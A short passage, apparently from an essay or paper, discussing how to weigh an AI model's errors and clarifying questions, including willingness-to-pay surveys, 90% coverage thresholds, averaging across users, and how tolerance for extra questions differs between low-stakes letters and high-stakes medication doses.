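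Researchers could instead survey people about how much they would pay, or how many questions they would answer, to avoid each kind of error. But willingness to pay depends on income, and patients may not know how dangerous an error is. Someone would still have to decide whether these answers should set the scale.

A scale that counts a request as settled once the assistant can serve 90% of users treats failing the other 10% as acceptable. That may be reasonable if they would have preferred a longer summary, but not if they are patients allergic to the usual drug. Averaging across users has the same weakness, because small benefits to many users can outweigh serious harm to a few.

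How much a clarifying question bothers the user also varies between domains. Ta and colleagues, whose benchmark penalizes unnecessary questions, acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high. A doctor might welcome a second question about a dose but be annoyed by one about the layout of a letter.
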